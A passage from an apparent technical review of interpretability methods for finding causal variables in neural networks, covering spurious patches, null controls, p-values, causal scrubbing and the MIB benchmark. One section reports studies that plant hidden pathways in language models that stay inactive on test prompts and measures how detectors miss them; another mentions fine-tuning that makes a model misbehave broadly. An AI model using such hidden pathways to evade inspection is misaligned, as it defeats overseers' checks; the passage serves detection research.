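and h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the source's answer. Every coordinate has a normal value, but the patch has broken the cancellation. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

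The other pernicious kind is a dormant change in behaviour, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the first network with a class C and a number c that represents the context. For the first altered B input, the scores for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5, and ties go to A. When c is below 0.75, the network answers A and the intervention seems to work, but when c is above 0.75, it answers C. The network doesn't classify any of the four ordinary inputs as C until c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only values of c below 0.75 would miss the change, and nobody can test every context.

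### Can researchers tell the two kinds apart?

Grant and colleagues offer a procedure for cases where a departure counts as harmless only if it leaves the output unchanged. They find the ordinary activations of the intended class that are closest to the patched activation and fit a flat surface to them. The departure is the part of the patched activation that lies off this surface. They add this part to many other ordinary activations and count it as harmless if the output hardly changes.

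This procedure doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism, but it can't replace that knowledge. In the three-unit network, patching 5 into 1 gave (1, 0, 5) along unit three and (3, 2, 1) along the disputed direction. The only ordinary activation with the intended value is (5, 0, 5), and the patched activations differ from it by (−4, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, −4). The output weights map both differences to zero, so the procedure classifies both as harmless. In a linear network, it does the same for every patch that gives exactly the right output.

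*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers, uses a cruder rule. It flags a patched activation more than 2 units from the average, measured by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for normal variation. It then labels the departure pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect of the original difference. But any successful patch has a large effect, so the rule would also label genuine patches pernicious if they left the normal region. The distance threshold also looks too low, because with the formula as written, a typical point from a bell-shaped distribution in 768 dimensions is about 28 units from the average.

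To test such rules, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models' tasks were choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. If a patch succeeded with the pathways enabled and failed with them disabled, it had used the wrong mechanism.

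They scored each detector by how often it rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Pathway pushes single neurons out of range | Every neuron stays in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
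| Procedure of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection onto nearby ordinary activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than guessing at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, which tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger one.

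The clamping tests rerun the patched model while holding each MLP neuron in later layers within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The high scores in the middle column are partly guaranteed by the setup, because some planted neurons are normally always zero and clamping switches them off. The last column is a harder test because only the combination of values is abnormal, as in the cancellation example. No detector was reliable across models on this test.

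Liu and Chen also applied clamping to models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push single neurons out of that range. In models with planted pathways, clamping caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when none did.

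Liu and Chen found more cases that looked suspicious when they barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found or the main direction in which activations vary. On verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this restricted search's 154 successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. They could not confirm that these successes were false because the true mechanism was not known.

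### Training patches to stay near normal activations

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues penalise departures during the search, without sorting them into harmless and pernicious. They use a penalty that Grant (2025) designed in *Model Alignment Search* for comparing two networks when researchers can't intervene on one of them, as with a brain.

For each training pair, the proposed algorithm specifies the values that its variables should have after the patch. The researcher collects ordinary inputs with those values and averages their activations to get a target t. If p is the patched activation, the penalty is

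L_CL = ½‖p − t‖² − ½cos(p, t)

The first term is small when the two activations are close together, and the second is lowest when they point the same way. CL stands for "counterfactual latent", the name for t. The search then minimises

L_total = L_DAS + εL_CL

where L_DAS is the usual loss and ε sets the strength of the penalty.

In the Alpaca experiment, small values of ε reduced the EMD while IIA held steady. The main drawback is the data required. Few of the existing prompts had the required values, so Grant and colleagues generated a matching prompt for every training pair. For some algorithms, no such prompt can exist. For example, if an addition algorithm stores both the full sum of the units digits and whether to carry, no ordinary input has units digits that add up to 11 and no carry.

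They also tested a version that drops L_DAS and applies the penalty separately to the dimensions assigned to each variable. The network was a small classifier with ten classes defined by two features. The EMD along those features was 0.032 with the usual loss and 0.007 with the new one, while IIA rose from 0.997 to 0.9988. The new loss also did better when they fitted the map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 searches, a higher EMD in training was associated with a lower IIA on the other group, and this relation accounted for 73% of the variance. However, the searches used three losses, so other differences between the losses may explain part of the relation.

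A loss that ignores the output doesn't measure whether later layers respond to a direction, so a disconnected direction that tracks the variable could satisfy it. In the synthetic task, high IIA showed that later layers did respond.

Liu and Chen tried a related penalty on GPT-2 small, which keeps later MLP activations near those of ordinary runs with the intended answer. In tests on the pronoun task where the planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, nearly all successful DAS patches used those pathways without the penalty, and fewer than 5% did with it. The penalty lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

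The penalty helped much less in the restricted search, which could not use the genuine mechanism. That search still succeeded on 17 to 41% of pairs, and at least 92% of these successes used the planted pathways. So the penalty can steer a search towards a real mechanism if one is available, but it doesn't reliably make the search fail if none is available, as is the case when a researcher's hypothesis is false.

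Other researchers change the path of the intervention instead of the loss. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicts numbers that follow a bell curve, and the aim is to shift the curve's centre from 300 to 500. Moving the activation in a straight line towards the activations for 700 made the predictions too spread out by the time they reached 500. Following the curved path that ordinary activations trace kept the spread close to its usual width. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies the same idea to other tasks. Both methods first need enough ordinary activations to map the path.

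### Why isn't it enough to look normal?

A parasite feature can pass even a perfect test for abnormal activations, because the network may use its steering direction on other inputs. A patch may then move the network to what Sutter and colleagues call "somewhere the model visits naturally, just not from these inputs".

We can see this with the numbers from the earlier example of a parasite. Let the first coordinate separate masculine subjects (−2.5) from feminine ones (2.5), and the second control the verb, with −2 for singular subjects. Patching "the woman" into "the man" moves the activation from (−2.5, −2) to (2.5, 2.5), and the verb becomes plural. If "the women" normally produces an activation near (2.5, 2.5), the patched state is ordinary. It looks abnormal only if we compare it with singular subjects, so the answer depends on which inputs we count as normal.

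Clamping could miss this parasite too, because it takes its ranges from ordinary runs with the same output, here a plural verb. Grant and colleagues' penalty is more likely to catch it. Its target under the false rule that gender controls the verb is the average activation for feminine singular subjects, (2.5, −2). The patched activation is 4.5 away from this target, although it may coincide with the activation for "the women". The target also produces a singular verb, whereas L_DAS rewards a plural one, so the two parts of the loss conflict. IIA should therefore fall if ε is large enough, but Grant and colleagues did not test this.

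The penalty and L_DAS conflict because the model does not follow the false rule in ordinary runs. The carry is a harder case because Llama does add correctly. If the algorithm stores only the last digit of the units' sum, the target for changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81 can come from ordinary sums such as 20 + 61. Those activations already lead to the answer 81, so the penalty and L_DAS no longer conflict, even if the model never uses the fitted direction to carry.

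## Would the search also have succeeded on a false hypothesis?

Researchers can test a patch by looking for unusual activations. They can also test the search itself with a null control, which means running the same search where they know the hypothesis is false and comparing the scores. A high score supports a hypothesis only if the search produces low scores for false ones.

Suppose a researcher's search for a variable reaches an IIA of 90% on a task with so many possible answers that guessing would score close to zero. The researcher then makes up twenty false hypotheses and runs a search for each, with the same kind of map and the same budget. If these searches average 86%, the original score is weak evidence, because the search does almost as well on false hypotheses. If they average 15%, the original score is much stronger evidence, because the search usually fails when the hypothesis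 is false.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the task. The analysis tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues apply the lesson to neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They use "dead salmon" for an explanation that a full analysis produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and compared the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentences' sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the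 correction for multiple tests, which they expect would remove these results. The harder cases they describe are results that are clearly better than guessing but no better than those from a randomised network.

Earlier work used similar controls. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model, and found that the maps could still look plausible after randomising the model's weights. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes, in which each word has a fixed but randomly chosen label. If a probe learns these labels as easily as real ones, we can learn little about the network from it.

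Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, carried control tasks over to DAS. They compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, and found that DAS was powerful enough to make a model follow arbitrary mappings from inputs to outputs. They therefore adjusted each method's score for its success on an arbitrary mapping. These are the results for Pythia-1b, on a logarithmic scale of how far a patch shifts the odds:

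| Method | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

After the adjustment, DAS scored lower than the probe in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. This doesn't mean the DAS directions are spurious, since a network can contain both a direction it uses and others that produce arbitrary outputs. But the raw scores exaggerated the advantage of DAS, and comparing DAS only with random directions would not have revealed this.

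### Three kinds of control

A researcher can randomise the network, falsify the hypothesis or shuffle the labels.

| Control | What a low score helps to rule out | How the control can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random or untrained weights | The search would succeed in this architecture without any training | Random networks still carry information about the input, but have not learned to use it |
| False variable or output rule | The search can make the trained network fit almost any hypothesis | The false hypothesis may be harder to fit, or partly true |
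| Shuffled labels | The search succeeds by memorising its training data | No search can predict random labels for new inputs |

Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. They caution that the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the input word vectors and survives random layers.

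In a third test, they kept those input vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the activations after the last random layer still explained 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so this control separates what the layers have learned from what the input already provides.

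These experiments used probes, but the same problem affects searches for causal variables. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% even in random language models. A low score on a random network can also mislead. Such a network has not learned to carry information from a subject to its verb, so a search for a link between gender and verb number might fail there and still find a parasite feature in the trained model. Makelov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by randomising only one MLP in GPT-2 small.

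Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating a layer's activations at random, but this doesn't work as a control for DAS. If later layers undo the rotation, DAS can reach the same best score as before, because it already searches over all rotations. If later layers don't undo it, the rotation breaks the network.

Researchers can test the search with a false hypothesis in the trained network, where parasite features can arise. One way is to keep the variable and change its effect, as Sutter and colleagues did when they made the carry shift sums by numbers other than 10. Another is to keep the effect and change the variable, as in the search that linked gender to verb number. A thorough study would include both, because they test different halves of the link between input and output.

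The original hypothesis may still be true even if the search also succeeds on a false one. The three-unit network, with hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), copies its input x. An algorithm that stores the input as z and outputs 2z − x also copies the input in an ordinary run, because z equals x. Patching z from a source with input 5 into a base with input 1 makes the algorithm output 2·5 − 1 = 9.

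Patching along (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives exactly this answer. The hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds 8/3 to each unit, and the output rises by 2·(8/3) + 8/3 = 8. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the algorithm's IIA is 100%, even though the algorithm is false if we treat the units as the network's real parts. The simpler claim that unit three carries the input is still true. The control shows only that a perfect IIA can't distinguish the false algorithm from this true claim.

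The false hypothesis must also differ enough from the true one. "The units add up to more than 8" agrees with the carry on 90 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so this variable would also score high in a network that stores the carry. A rule that requires words the model almost never produces, on the other hand, may fail because those words are hard to elicit. Good false hypotheses use outputs about as common as the real ones, and variables that split the inputs about as evenly as the real variable but are unrelated to it.

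**Shuffled labels.** If we assign the labels "masculine" and "feminine" to sentences at random, even a search that easily finds parasites will do no better than chance on new sentences, though it may memorise the training ones. A low score with shuffled labels is evidence against overfitting but not against parasites, which follow a consistent rule. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are harder to pass because a word keeps its label wherever it appears.

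Shuffling is most useful when researchers repeat the whole search on the shuffled data. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this for directions that represent which answer option a prompt hints at. It also compares those directions with random ones whose spread matches that of ordinary activations. The shuffled control was stricter because it includes any effect the fitting procedure produces by itself. The shuffled data don't match the real data perfectly, since shuffling changes which options appear together in training. Across 200 reshufflings of each data split, the shuffled data always determined the direction at least as well as the real data.

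Shuffling can also destroy too much structure. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests whether certain measures predict how well 21 models transfer between languages. For one measure, shuffling the transfer scores across all the models gave a p-value of 0.0001. Shuffling only within families of related models gave 0.405, so the original result might reflect only differences between families. Sentences built from a few templates can cause the same problem in a search for causal directions, and shuffling within each template fixes it.

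### From scores to p-values

To compare a score with its controls, count how many of the B control searches scored at least as high as the real one. If k did, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real search as one of the possible results, so p cannot be zero. With 20 controls the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

In the invented example, the average of 86% is compatible with different p-values:

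| Scores of the twenty false hypotheses | Number at 90% or above | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average 86%, widely spread | 6 | 0.33 |
| Average 86%, all between 84% and 88% | 0 | 0.048 |
| Average 15%, all below 40% | 0 | 0.048 |

The last two rows have the same p-value, although the real hypothesis leads by 4 points in one and by 75 in the other. Researchers should therefore report the size of the lead and its uncertainty along with the p-value. If the score of 90% came from 200 independent pairs, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 94%, so a lead of 4 points could be due to chance in which pairs were tested. If the 200 pairs reuse the same 20 sentences, the interval should be wider.

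The formula also assumes that, if the real hypothesis were false, it would be as likely as any of the controls to rank first. Random reshuffling can guarantee this. If a researcher makes up the false hypotheses instead, the assumption isn't guaranteed, so the rank is still a useful description but the p-value is only approximate.

When a study runs several tests, each needs a stricter threshold. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of deleting a direction with the effects of deleting 500 random directions from the same layer, and corrects for eight tests with Holm's method. Under this method, the smallest of the eight p-values must be at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625, to count as significant at the 5% level. A test needs at least 159 random directions to produce a p-value that small, so twenty would be too few.

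### The best of many searches

Searches for causal directions usually involve many more than eight attempts. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* describes training a separate patch at every template position in every layer. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, do much the same and report the highest score across layers. Choosing the highest score is a sensible way to locate a variable, but that score will be high partly because it was selected from so many.

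Suppose a researcher runs 480 searches, using 3 random starting points for each combination of 32 layers and 5 token positions. If a false hypothesis had an independent 1% chance of passing each search, it would have a 99% chance of passing at least once. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the researcher can't know how much lower without a control.

One safeguard is to choose the best search result on one set of data and test it on another. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* chooses among searches from three random starting points, then fixes the chosen patch before testing it on new problems. A patch that scored well by chance on the first set has no advantage on the second. But a spurious direction that works on every input will pass the second test too, and 480 searches offer more chances to find one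 than a single search.

The control should therefore also repeat the selection. For each false hypothesis, the researcher runs all 480 searches, keeps the best score, and compares it with the best score for the real hypothesis. Twenty false hypotheses would take 9,600 searches. Testing each location separately, with the 0.05 threshold divided by 480 to correct for multiple tests, would take at least 9,599 controls per location.

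*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the best result from the real labels with the best results from shuffled labels. The researchers searched for the feature whose average activation differed most between two sets of inputs, and found a difference of 31.55. They then shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the search each time. The largest differences from these searches averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p = 1/201. This is convincing evidence that some feature responds to the difference between the inputs, but it doesn't show that the feature affects the output.

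### Matching the effort

A fair control matches the real search in its class of map, number of dimensions, and amount and variety of training data. It also matches the number of training steps, locations and random starts, and the freedom to adjust settings. If a researcher tunes the learning rate for the real hypothesis and reuses it for the false ones, the control is at a disadvantage.

Random directions rarely meet this standard because nobody has optimised them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether removing a particular subspace during fine-tuning prevents narrow training data from making a model misbehave much more broadly. Removing a random subspace of the same size, in the same layers, had almost no effect. But a random subspace with k of the 5,120 dimensions contains only about k/5,120 of an activation's squared length, far less than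 the subspace under study. The researchers acknowledge that removing any heavily used subspace might have the same effect. They also drew only one random subspace, so their three repeated runs don't show how much the result varies between random subspaces.

Testing on a different task can make random controls more informative. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched Pythia-410M for attention heads that respond to how often symbols appear in a prompt. They then switched off eight of them while the model judged which of two claims more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The search used different prompts from the test, so picking the best of many scores can't easily explain the difference. We would still need to run the search with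 a false target to know how often it finds influential heads whatever the target.

Researchers can create several kinds of null with a single run of the network or less, which is why Méloux and colleagues argue that controls take little compute. But DAS also requires training a new map for each null. If the full set of searches would take too much compute, a researcher can cut the number of layers and starting points equally for the real and false hypotheses. Cutting them only for the false ones would make the real score look better than it is.

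### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues think null controls are only a minimum. They want researchers to treat any explanation as an estimate from limited data. A study should first state which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations it considers, and how it measures error. In DAS, the questions are what outcome each patch produces, and the explanations are alignments between the algorithm and the network. IIA is then 1 minus the average error. Researchers often report IIA as a single number, although it depends on the sampled pairs and often on where the search started.

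Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much error remains and how much the result varies between random starts, datasets and analysis choices. They also recommend reporting all the explanations when several fit equally well. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses for later testing.

Better statistics can't always identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is true if either unit is true. A circuit that keeps only A gives the right output for every input, and so does one that keeps only B, so more data of the same kind would not help choose between them.

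Intervening on one unit does help distinguish the circuits. If X is false and we set A to true, the full network outputs true, but the circuit with only B outputs false. Setting B to true instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. We can see which interventions to try in this small network, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding interventions that separate the candidates in a large network is an unsolved problem.

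## How can one check that the network uses what was found?

A search that clearly beats its null controls has found something it would not find for most false hypotheses, but its score still measures only patched runs. To claim that the network uses a direction to represent a variable when nobody intervenes, a researcher needs more evidence. Activations along the direction should vary with the variable on ordinary inputs. Earlier components should write to the direction, and later components should read from it. Removing it should worsen performance on the task, and it should help predict behaviour on new inputs. A spurious direction can pass some of these checks, so a researcher needs to know which errors each one can miss.

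### Does the direction vary on ordinary inputs?

The simplest check is to run the network without patching, project its activations onto the direction and compare the projections for different values of the variable. The best inputs differ only in that variable, like two sentences with the names in opposite orders. This check exposes a purely dormant direction, which could steer the output but along which the activations hardly vary between these inputs.

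Measuring how much the activations vary along the whole direction does not expose a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, because the disconnected part supplies the variation. The researcher should also measure the variation along the part that later layers can read, which in an MLP is the row-space part. If the search used a general linear map, the direction it reads and the direction it writes need separate checks. In the search that linked gender to verb number, for example, the activation should vary with gender along the read direction but hardly at all along the write direction, which controls the verb.

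A direction may also track something that only correlates with the variable. A carry is more common when the units digits are large, so a direction that tracks their sum would separate most additions that carry from those that don't. To tell the two apart, a researcher can plot the projection onto the direction against the sum of the units digits. The projection should jump between 9 and 10 and stay roughly flat elsewhere if the direction tracks the carry, but rise steadily if it tracks the sum.

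### Which components write it?

In the residual stream, a researcher can work out exactly where the variation comes from. The activation is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs, so

v·source − v·base = the sum, over these terms, of v·(term on the source) − v·(term on the base)

After layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the residual stream is the sum of 118 terms: the outputs of 108 heads and 9 MLPs, and the initial vector. The terms with large differences come from the components that write the variable. The researcher can then trace the variable further back by patching the inputs of those components to find out what they respond to.

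Tracing can show that a direction encodes something simpler than the proposed variable. For example, if nearly all the difference comes from the token's initial vector, the direction probably encodes which word is present rather than a relation the model has computed.

But a parasite feature can have real writers, since some components will write gender to the residual stream whether or not anything uses it to choose a verb. Tracing writers is also less informative inside an MLP, because the hidden activation keeps some information about much of what the MLP receives.

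### Which components read it?

To find which later components read a direction, one can calculate how strongly each would respond if the activation moved along it. Makelov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small's name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Before a head computes where to attend, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix. The rescaling varies little between examples, so the calculation is approximately linear and a gradient gives a good estimate even for large changes. When they patched only the part of the gradient direction that these heads can read, the logit difference fell by 106%, compared with 111.5% for the whole direction.

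A large gradient rules out a disconnected direction, but a dormant direction can have a large gradient too. The researcher should therefore compare how the components that read the direction respond to the patch with how they respond in ordinary runs. Path patching does this by giving one component the patched activation while the others still receive the base input's activation. If the network uses the direction for the variable, the component should respond much as it does to ordinary inputs where the variable has the new value.

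This comparison should expose the link between gender and verb number. After the patch, the components that determine the verb respond as if the subject were plural, but they don't respond that way to an ordinary sentence about one woman. The comparison can miss components that matter only in combination, because each one's response may be small.

### What does a bottleneck rule out?

A bottleneck is a site that every path from the components that write information to those that read it must pass through. At a single token, the residual stream is a bottleneck for everything the model has computed there so far.

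A variable can bypass an MLP, so a direction inside the MLP can be dormant while later layers still receive the variable. Searching at a bottleneck removes spurious solutions that rely on such a bypass, because the directions that later layers read there must vary with the variable in ordinary runs.

The argument assumes that the model passes the variable to those readers. If that assumption is false, the protection fails, which is why Sutter and colleagues could find parasite features in the residual stream. The protection also fails if the variable reaches the output through other tokens, so the effect of copying the whole activation is still a useful comparison.

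### What happens when the direction is removed?

The usual test of necessity replaces the activation's projection onto the direction with its average over ordinary inputs. If the network needs the direction, accuracy should fall. Little or no loss is evidence that the task doesn't require the direction, even if a patch can exploit it. For example, removing the plane that Sutter and colleagues fitted for the carry left accuracy on addition at 98.8%.

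Removal is also an intervention, however, and it can create the dependence it is supposed to measure. In the three-unit network, the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Suppose x averages zero. Removing the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

(x/2, −x/2, x)

and the output is −x + x = 0. The network seems to need the direction. But if we replace units one and two separately with their own averages, the hidden state is (0, 0, x) and the output is still x. Removing the mixed direction pushed unit two away from zero, just as patching it did.

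The same could happen in GPT-2 small. The average lies halfway between the two name orders, so removing the MLP direction should move the activation half as far as patching it. If the logit difference changes in proportion, it would fall by about 23%, half of the 46.7% drop from patching. Removing the null-space and row-space parts separately would lower it by only about 7%. A researcher who removed only the fitted direction might therefore wrongly conclude that the model relies on it, and removing the parts separately avoids this mistake.

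Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network doesn't use a component, because removing it may have little effect if other components compensate. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that some normally inactive components of language models do this when researchers remove an earlier component. Wang and colleagues found examples in GPT-2 small, which they called backup name movers.

Suppose a direction normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup adds 2.5 only when the direction is missing. Removing the direction then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. The researcher can measure the full effect of 3 by recording the backup's output in an ordinary run and holding it at that value while removing the direction.

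This requires some knowledge of which later components read the direction. If the researcher froze every later component, those that read the direction could not respond to its removal, and it would appear unnecessary even if it works through them. A small loss is therefore more convincing when other evidence supports it. For the carry, the map of outputs over the fitted plane provided such evidence, because it did not depend on removing anything.

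### Does the direction predict behaviour on new inputs?

In a transfer test, the researcher fixes the direction, writes down what patching it should do, and then patches it on inputs increasingly unlike the training examples. These could start with new names, then move to new sentence templates, variants of the task and ordinary text. Success on distant inputs is evidence against memorisation and against a direction that works only because of a quirk in one template.

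Geiger and colleagues demand this because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and a task usually has no sharp boundary. They also worry that a supervised search may find a variable that the network realises only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. A further test would be to fine-tune the model slightly and check whether the same direction still works.

The researcher can also use the direction's value to make predictions without patching. Geiger and colleagues hold that a representation must be able to misrepresent, so the value should sometimes be wrong, and those errors should help explain the network's mistakes. For example, if the direction thought to encode the carry has the value "no carry" for 27 + 64, a model that uses it should answer 81 instead of 91. Llama 3.1 8B makes too few mistakes on two-digit sums for a good test, so the researcher would need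 harder sums.

Even this can't distinguish a variable that the network uses from an unused copy, because both would be wrong on the same inputs. Successful patching on new inputs also doesn't rule out a spurious direction that works on every input, like the one in the three-unit network.

### Can a researcher test everything the hypothesis leaves out?

In 2022 Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which tests a whole hypothesis instead of one direction. The hypothesis specifies which parts of the network carry which variables and treats everything else as irrelevant. The procedure then replaces each part's activation with one from a different input that should make no difference:

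- A part that carries a variable receives its activation from another input with the same value of that variable.
- An irrelevant part receives its activation from a random input.

Causal scrubbing keeps the variables in the hypothesis the same, changes everything else, and tests whether the network performs as well as before, as it should if the hypothesis is right. Ordinary patching instead changes a variable and tests for a predicted change in the output.

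Suppose a network decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, and a researcher thinks that one group of its neurons stores "left pair equal", another stores "right pair equal", and the rest are irrelevant. To test this on the input (A, A, B, C), the researcher can replace the first group's activations with those from (D, D, E, F), whose left pair is also equal, and the second group's with those from (G, H, I, J), whose right pair is also unequal. All other neurons take their activations from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "false". If the first group instead stores the identity of the first object, and later layers compare it with the second, the change from A to D should cause errors.

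Causal scrubbing can reject a hypothesis that leaves out the path the network actually uses. In the three-unit network, suppose a researcher claims that units one and two carry the input x and unit three is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing then replaces unit three's value with its value for a random input z. This changes the output from x to z, so the hypothesis fails.

But the result depends on the parts we choose. Suppose the hypothesis is that the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries x and everything at right angles to it is irrelevant. We keep the projection for x and take the rest of the hidden state from z. This is the same as patching x into z along that direction, so the output is x and the hypothesis passes. At a single site, scrubbing everything except one direction is a patch with the base and source exchanged, so it can't expose a spurious direction that works perfectly under patching.

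Another known weakness is that two mistakes in a hypothesis can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose components P, Q and R all affect the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, but the hypothesis includes only P and treats Q and R as irrelevant. The test replaces the signals from Q and R with signals from random prompts, which contain other names, so the replacements favour neither the right name nor the wrong one.

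| Kind of prompt | P | Q | R | Full network | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the prompts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Second half | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Q and R both matter, and the hypothesis gives the wrong logit difference on every prompt. It still appears perfect because the average is the same before and after scrubbing. Comparing the original and scrubbed runs prompt by prompt would reveal the errors. The problem is more serious after an automated search, because optimising the average can select omissions whose errors cancel.

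### How do search methods compare on a shared benchmark?

The checks are easier to judge when different methods face the same tasks. *MIB* provides a track for methods that locate causal variables. It has five groups of tasks:

- choosing the right name out of two
- multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt
- two-digit arithmetic
- school science questions
- RAVEL, in which a method tries to isolate one attribute of a city, such as its continent, from others such as its country

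The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

Researchers train on one set, adjust their settings on a second and can check progress on a public test set. Most tasks also have a private test set, and researchers can be scored on it only by uploading the fitted map. The private set for the name task uses new names and objects, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. Training sets range from 110 examples for multiple-choice questions to 100,000 for RAVEL.

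Arad and colleagues list the original results alongside two variants of DAS that one team entered later in 2025. These are the interchange intervention accuracies (IIA) for three variables in Llama 3.1 8B, each in its best layer:

| Method | Continent of a city | Position of the right option | Carry the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83% | 91% | 65% |
| Learned selection of neurons | 80% | 73% | 58% |
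| Learned selection of principal components | 74% | 74% | 56% |
| Learned selection of sparse autoencoder features | 72% | 65% | 55% |
| Copying the whole activation | 62% | 68% | 45% |
| Later variant, orthogonal | 89% | – | 65% |
| Later variant, non-linear | 89% | 94% | – |

DAS scored highest of the original methods on all three variables, though not in every model. For the carry in Gemma 2, selecting neurons scored 43% and DAS 35%. The later variants clearly improved on DAS for RAVEL, where they also raised the scores for country and language. The gain on the position of the right option is less convincing because each test set for that variable has only 50 questions. The orthogonal variant did no better than DAS on the carry.

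According to Arad and colleagues, the non-linear variant passes the features through a small neural network only during training. Some of its advantage may therefore come from easier optimisation rather than from a more flexible final map. They still ask for more controls, because the map might learn a variable that the model does not use.

The benchmark ranks methods by IIA, but a spurious solution can also score highly on IIA, so the ranking doesn't establish which variables the models use. Sutter and colleagues reached at least 96.6% on the carry with the map they consider parasitic, over 30 points above the best score in the table. The private test set would not lower the map's score, since the map also works on sums outside its training data. A high rank is therefore good evidence that a method finds effective interventions, but much weaker evidence that those interventions are faithful.

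### Do the methods recover a mechanism that is already known?

A stronger test uses models built or trained to contain a particular mechanism. *MIB* includes one such model, from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. Each method scores every connection in the model, and the benchmark measures how often a randomly chosen connection from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. A result of 1 means that every connection in the circuit scores higher than every connection outside it.

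The results ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Five attribution methods, which estimate each connection's effect from gradients, scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Random scores gave 0.44 but should average 0.5, so chance can shift a result by at least 0.06, and small differences between methods may mean little.

Even 0.81 leaves many errors. If a circuit has 10 of a network's 100 connections, a typical connection in the circuit would rank below about 17 of the 90 outside it, so taking the 10 highest scores would often miss much of the circuit. The measure also doesn't show how often a method recovers the whole circuit.

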